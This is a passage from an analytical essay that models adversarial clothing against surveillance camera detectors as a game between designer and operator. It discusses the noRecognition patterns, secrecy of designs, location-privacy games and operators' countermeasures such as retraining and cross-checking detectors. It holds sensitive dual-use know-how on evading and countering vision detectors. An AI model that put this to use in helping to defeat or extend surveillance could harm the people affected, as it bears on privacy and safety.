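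The pandemic therefore supports the prediction that vendors respond quickly when the losses are huge and obvious. It is little help in estimating how large losses must be before vendors respond, because these were far above almost any plausible threshold. A garment with a few hundred or a few thousand wearers would be a better test, but no such case seems to have been studied.

Masks also differ from printed patterns in ways that affect both sides of the formula. A mask hides the nose and mouth, so some information is lost that no amount of training can recover. A patterned shirt leaves the person in full view, which could make the remaining errors easier to remove. Most masks looked much alike, and the NIST researchers used only plain colours, leaving out patterned masks, including those their makers advertised as a way to defeat face recognition. Nobody was redesigning ordinary surgical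 masks to beat each new version of the software, as a clothing designer might.

The biggest difference is that nurses, commuters and office staff wanted the software to recognise them, so they faced the camera and complained when it didn't. People in adversarial clothing have good reason to keep quiet about a missed detection, and the operator has to find it without their help.

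## Can the operator learn the design at all?

An operator who has the means to respond still has to know what to respond to. In a Stackelberg game, the follower sees the leader's commitment, but a camera operator may know much less. The operator might have the file used to print the garment, footage of someone wearing it, or only an idea of how the designer makes such patterns.

### A file, some footage or a method

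When makers post their best patterns online, a vendor can use the design file to retrain the detector before anyone wears the shirt. If the cameras have also been updated by then, the response lag is zero.

Footage is a poorer copy of the design than the original file, because cloth folds, light changes its colours and a distant camera blurs fine detail. But the detector works from the same camera's pictures, so the footage must also contain whatever fools the detector, unless compression removes it before storage. The vendor therefore doesn't need to reconstruct the file, but it does need several views, since a recording of someone's back doesn't show the front.

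Knowing only the method is different again. Suppose a program generates the designs and no two garments are alike. Write $G$ for the distribution of designs that the program produces and, as before, $L(\theta,x)$ for the error of a detector with weights $\theta$ on people wearing design $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\Big[\min_\theta L(\theta,x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[L(\theta,x)\big] \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_{x} L(\theta,x),$$

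where the maximum is over everything the program can produce. On the left, the operator learns each wearer's design and trains a detector for it. In the middle, the operator knows only $G$ and trains one detector on typical output. On the right is adversarial training against the program's worst design. The first inequality holds because a detector made for one design does at least as well on it as any other detector, and the second because an average can't exceed the worst case.

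The gap between the left and the middle is how much the wearer gains by keeping the draw secret. In the invented game with two designs and two detectors, secrecy raised the evasion rate from 10% to 50%. If one detector works against everything the program produces, the gap is zero.

### Patterns that stay off the internet

Bill Swearingen's noRecognition, the project behind the patterned Toyota he drove past a Flock camera at DEF CON in August 2026, relies on this kind of secrecy. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he worked on it at home for a year, at first trying to defeat open-source detectors one at a time. He then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. His program tests a pattern against detection software and adjusts it if the software still identifies the object. By August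 it was producing new patterns every minute.

According to Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), the project keeps its strongest designs off its website so that camera operators can't train on them. The first products were a neck gaiter, a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, stickers and patches, in runs of 50. Each item was to have a pattern generated for a single person.

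Some customers may not get a unique pattern. Runs of 50 for three garments make 150 items, but *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports 1,138 Kickstarter backers by 4 September. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news report, describes the unique "one of one" item as one option among others. Unless Swearingen enlarged the runs, many backers presumably chose stickers or will share a pattern.

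Swearingen also knows more about the operator's software than the operator knows about his patterns. According to rawveg, Swearingen took apart the model file that Flock ships on its cameras, so he can compute patterns against the detector actually in use. Flock could make this harder by running its next detector on its own servers, where nobody could copy it from a camera, but it would have to send far more video over the network.

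### What 31.7 million tests measured

Fast Company puts the number of digital tests at 31.7 million. This figure measures how long the program has searched but not how often the patterns work, because a program that learns by trial and error can fail millions of times before finding one good design.

Swearingen told Fast Company that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". Two press reports that seem to disagree can therefore both be true. TechSpot reports his statement that the program has produced patterns that can defeat all 11 algorithms he tested, while Centrum.cz reports the project's admission that it has no pattern that reliably fools all 11. Each model can be fooled by some pattern, but a shirt buyer has to choose one pattern without knowing which model the next camera uses.

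Beating all 11 would be a very demanding standard in any case. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on an amateur-radio blog, lists five that find people, four that find faces and two that compare faces. A shirt that leaves the face uncovered has little chance against the six that work on faces, so a fairer test for clothing would be whether one pattern can beat the five person detectors.

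The same post reports that, in simulation, garments covering the whole body evaded a detector taken from a real camera in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%) and an ordinary YOLOv5 in 90%. The program had not optimised its patterns on the people used in these trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the first figure would be about three percentage points.

Nobody appears to have checked this figure, and the post is a second-hand summary that isn't always reliable. For example, it calls the project open-source, although Swearingen withholds his best patterns. It does describe a sensible control, in which each pattern is tested against a plain black garment of the same size, because covering a body can reduce detection whatever the print. If black cloth causes misses in 10% of trials and the pattern in 65%, the pattern itself accounts for 55 percentage points. But 148 out of 240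 is the total number of misses, and the post gives no matching figure for black cloth, so the pattern's own contribution could be well below 61.7 points.

The drive past the Flock camera is some evidence that a printed pattern worked outdoors on a real system, which no simulation can provide, but it was one test of one car with one camera. Centrum.cz notes that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a complete video. A car is an easier surface than a shirt, because its panels don't wrinkle as it moves. The 61.7% figure is for people but comes from a digital test, so neither result gives an evasion rate for a noRecognition shirt on a person in the street.

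Secrecy makes that gap harder to close. A laboratory could publish an evasion rate without publishing the pattern. But if every customer has a different pattern, a test of one shirt gives only a rough idea of how well another will work. Suppose half the patterns evade a camera 80% of the time and the other half 40%. The average is 60%, but every customer's shirt does 20 percentage points better or worse than that.

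### Leading without giving the secret away

In some privacy games, the user can commit first, tell the adversary the exact rule and still keep something secret. Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Protecting Location Privacy*, studied phone apps that need to know roughly where the user is, where the phone protects the user by sending an altered location. The user moves first by choosing the rule for altering it. The adversary knows this rule, sees the altered location and tries to work out the true one.

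Write $\psi(r)$ for the probability that the user is at place $r$, $f(r'|r)$ for the probability that the phone then sends $r'$, and $d(\hat r,r)$ for the adversary's error in guessing $\hat r$ when the truth is $r$. After seeing $r'$, the adversary makes the guess with the smallest expected error. The user's privacy is the error that remains on average:

$$\sum_{r'} \min_{\hat r} \sum_r \psi(r)\, f(r'|r)\, d(\hat r,r).$$

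The user chooses $f$ to make this as large as possible, subject to a limit on how much worse the app may work. The formula already includes the adversary's best reply, so a cleverer algorithm can't reduce the user's privacy further. The minimum can be written as linear inequalities, so the whole problem can be solved by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Shokri and colleagues tested the method on real location traces, and it protected users better than a simpler way of altering locations.

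In an invented example, a user is equally likely to be at either of two places 1 km apart, and the phone sends the wrong one 30% of the time. An adversary who knows this should accept the reported location, and will be wrong 30% of the time, for an average error of 0.3 km. Knowing the 30% rate doesn't reduce this error, because the adversary can't tell from a report whether it is true. If the adversary could also see which reports were false, the error would be zero.

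Even this protection weakens with repeated reports. If the user stays in one place and the phone sends nine reports, each with an independent 30% chance of being false, an adversary who goes with the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time.

*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) applies game theory to a problem closer to clothing. A user slightly alters the pixels of photos shared online so that software can't name the people in them. The recogniser may first process the photos to remove the effect, and the user doesn't know which countermeasure it will use. The paper derives a strategy for the user that caps the recognition rate whichever countermeasure the recogniser uses, and works it out for the best alteration and recognition methods of the time.

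Suppose the user has several alterations and uses number $i$ with probability $p_i$. If $a_{ij}$ is the recognition rate when the user applies alteration $i$ and the recogniser applies countermeasure $j$, the user solves

$$\min_p \max_j \sum_i p_i\, a_{ij}.$$

In a hypothetical example, one alteration limits the recognition rate to 10% if the recogniser blurs the photo and 50% if it crops it. A second alteration limits the rate to 40% with blurring and 20% with cropping. A user who applies the first alteration to a random third of the photos and the second to the rest limits the overall rate to 30%, whichever countermeasure the recogniser uses. With only one alteration, the lowest rate the user could guarantee is 40%.

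The bound covers only the countermeasures included in the calculation. If whoever runs the recogniser later finds one that identifies 80% of people under both alterations, the guaranteed identification rate rises from 30% to 80%, and photos already online can't be altered again. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues identified this weakness in photo protection generally.

### Different shirts in the same crowd

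A crowd in which everyone wears a different pattern is the clothing equivalent of the user's rule. Each garment is fixed, but to the operator, the next passer-by's design is a random draw, so the crowd makes a mixed commitment. noRecognition's patterns, each made for one person, would do this on a small scale.

The comparison with location privacy fails because a patterned shirt removes almost no information from the footage, and a human who watches it can still see a person. In principle, a detector could do the same for every pattern in $G$. An altered location, however, omits part of the truth, which no algorithm can recover. Shokri and colleagues' user therefore has a guarantee against any algorithm, while the crowd has one only against the detectors that exist so far.

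The operator can also see which pattern the generator produced. Cryptographers since the nineteenth century have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A pattern generator can't satisfy this principle once its patterns are worn, because the pattern on a shirt is the key and the wearer shows it to every camera on the street.

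Keeping the file offline therefore protects the design only until the wearer first goes out in it. One good view may then be enough to copy it. According to Fast Company, most of noRecognition's patterns are repeating tiles, because a tile survives the cutting of the fabric and remains visible whichever part of the garment the camera sees. A clear picture of one sleeve can thus give the operator the whole design. Whether a pattern works also depends on the size of the tile, which the operator can estimate by comparing it with the wearer's body.

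After that, a unique shirt protects its wearer mostly because the operator isn't interested in retraining for one person. The operator would also have to notice that there is a pattern to find.

### A missing person leaves little trace

A commenter on a Hackaday article about Simon Weckert's patterned fabric argued that analysts who watch the recordings can still work out the wearer's height and pick out their face. But if the operator relies on software output that no human checks, a person the software misses might be absent from the data, with no sign that anything is wrong. The commenter didn't claim to know which practice is more common. If nobody watches the footage, searching a list of detected people won't reveal anyone the software missed.

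The problem is worse if the system keeps only the clips in which it detected something, because the operator then has no footage of the misses. The operator can still learn something from the wearer's partial failures. A wearer whose shirt evades detection in 60% of frames is detected in the other 40%, and those frames show the pattern. A vendor could cut the pattern out and paste it onto images of other people.

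Errors caused by the wearer are also hard to notice among the system's ordinary errors. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, the town of Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car, but staff who are used to that many errors would be unlikely to investigate one more.

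Random checks are one way for an operator to find the misses. Suppose that staff watch a share $a$ of all passes in front of the cameras, and that a wearer passes $N$ times and goes completely undetected with probability $e$ each time. If passes are independent, the chance that staff see at least one of the misses is

$$1-(1-ae)^N.$$

With invented values of $a = 0.1\%$, $e = 50\%$ and $N = 500$ passes a year, staff have a 22% chance of noticing a lone wearer during the year. With 20 wearers, the chance that staff notice at least one rises to 99.3%, whether or not the 20 share a design. One discovery exposes everyone's pattern if they share a design, but if each wears a different one, staff will find on average only four or five of the 20 designs in the year.

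A less laborious method uses the weakness that Swearingen admits. If no pattern fools every detector, an operator can run a second, different detector over stored footage and list the frames in which only one of the two marks a person. The list will include wearers, but also many false detections, such as coat stands and shadows. Where the second detector is right, its rectangle also serves as the label that staff would otherwise have to draw by hand. The operator doesn't need to know anything about the design beforehand, but the method will miss a pattern that fools both detectors.

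People may spot the design even faster. Hackaday's writer thought Weckert's fabric made him very conspicuous, and a guard at a door can report, without any software, that no rectangle ever appears on the screen around someone wearing such a garment.

### Training on everything the generator might print

An operator who has found a few designs can try to deal with the rest in advance. Suppose that a crowd wears $n$ different designs and the operator trains on $k$ of them, which lowers their evasion rate from $e_0$ to $e_1$. Let $h$ be the share of that improvement that carries over to designs the detector has never seen. The average evasion rate in the crowd is then

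$$e_0 - (e_0-e_1)\left[\frac{k}{n} + h\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\right].$$

The table uses 1,000 designs, an evasion rate of 60% before training and 10% on designs used in training. All these numbers are invented.

| Share of the improvement that carries over | Operator trains on 50 designs | Operator trains on 500 designs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Half | 33.8% | 22.5% |
| Nine tenths | 14.8% | 12.5% |

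Unique patterns protect the crowd very well if nothing the operator learns from one design carries over to others, because the operator then has to collect designs one by one. If nine tenths carries over, collecting 50 designs helps the operator almost as much as collecting 500, and unique patterns protect the wearers little better than a shared one would.

Nobody has published a value of $h$ for noRecognition. There is some reason to expect a high one, because a single program produces all the designs and has presumably learned to repeat what works. rawveg, citing a Dark Reading report, writes that Swearingen tried shirts covered in text and shirts covered in human faces before he settled on dense geometric noise. If working patterns all belong to one visual family, an operator has less to learn. Ad-YOLO's small loss on held-back patches also suggests a high $h$, but training on square patches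 barely helped against clothing patterns of a different kind.

To train on a large sample, the operator needs a supply of designs. The examples on noRecognition's website are a start, even if they are the weaker ones, and a vendor could get more by backing a Kickstarter campaign. A copy of the program would be much better, because at one pattern a minute it would produce about 10,000 in a week, ten times as many as Metzen and colleagues used in their most successful training.

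Without a copy, the vendor can build an imitation by searching for patterns that defeat its own detector, as adversarial training does. Whether those patterns resemble Swearingen's depends on the search method. PBCAT's success against clothing not used in its training suggests that a vendor doesn't have to guess the generator exactly, but a poor guess may help very little.

Another reader of Hackaday predicted that operators would tune their software to look for the pattern and put its wearers at the top of the guard's screen. Someone replied that this would cause false alarms, much as software trained to find people in shaggy camouflage suits might detect a person in every bush. False alarms are less of a problem when the operator is looking for one known print, because software that flags it will seldom flag anything else. But if a generator can produce a broad range of patterns, software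 that flags all dense geometric noise may also flag a lot of ordinary knitwear. Operators can avoid most of this problem by training the detector to mark the wearer as a person rather than the cloth as suspicious.

The designer can respond by changing the program to produce a different family of patterns, but this helps only later customers. Shirts already sold still carry patterns from the old family. That family is larger than a single print but just as fixed, and an operator who has learned $G$ has learned all of it.

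A unique pattern also makes its wearer easier to trace, even without any retraining. A recording of a shirt that 50 people wear leaves 50 candidates, but if only one person has it, anyone searching the footage by eye or with image-matching software can connect the wearer at a banned meeting with the person in the same shirt outside their office the next morning. The seller may also have a record of who bought it.
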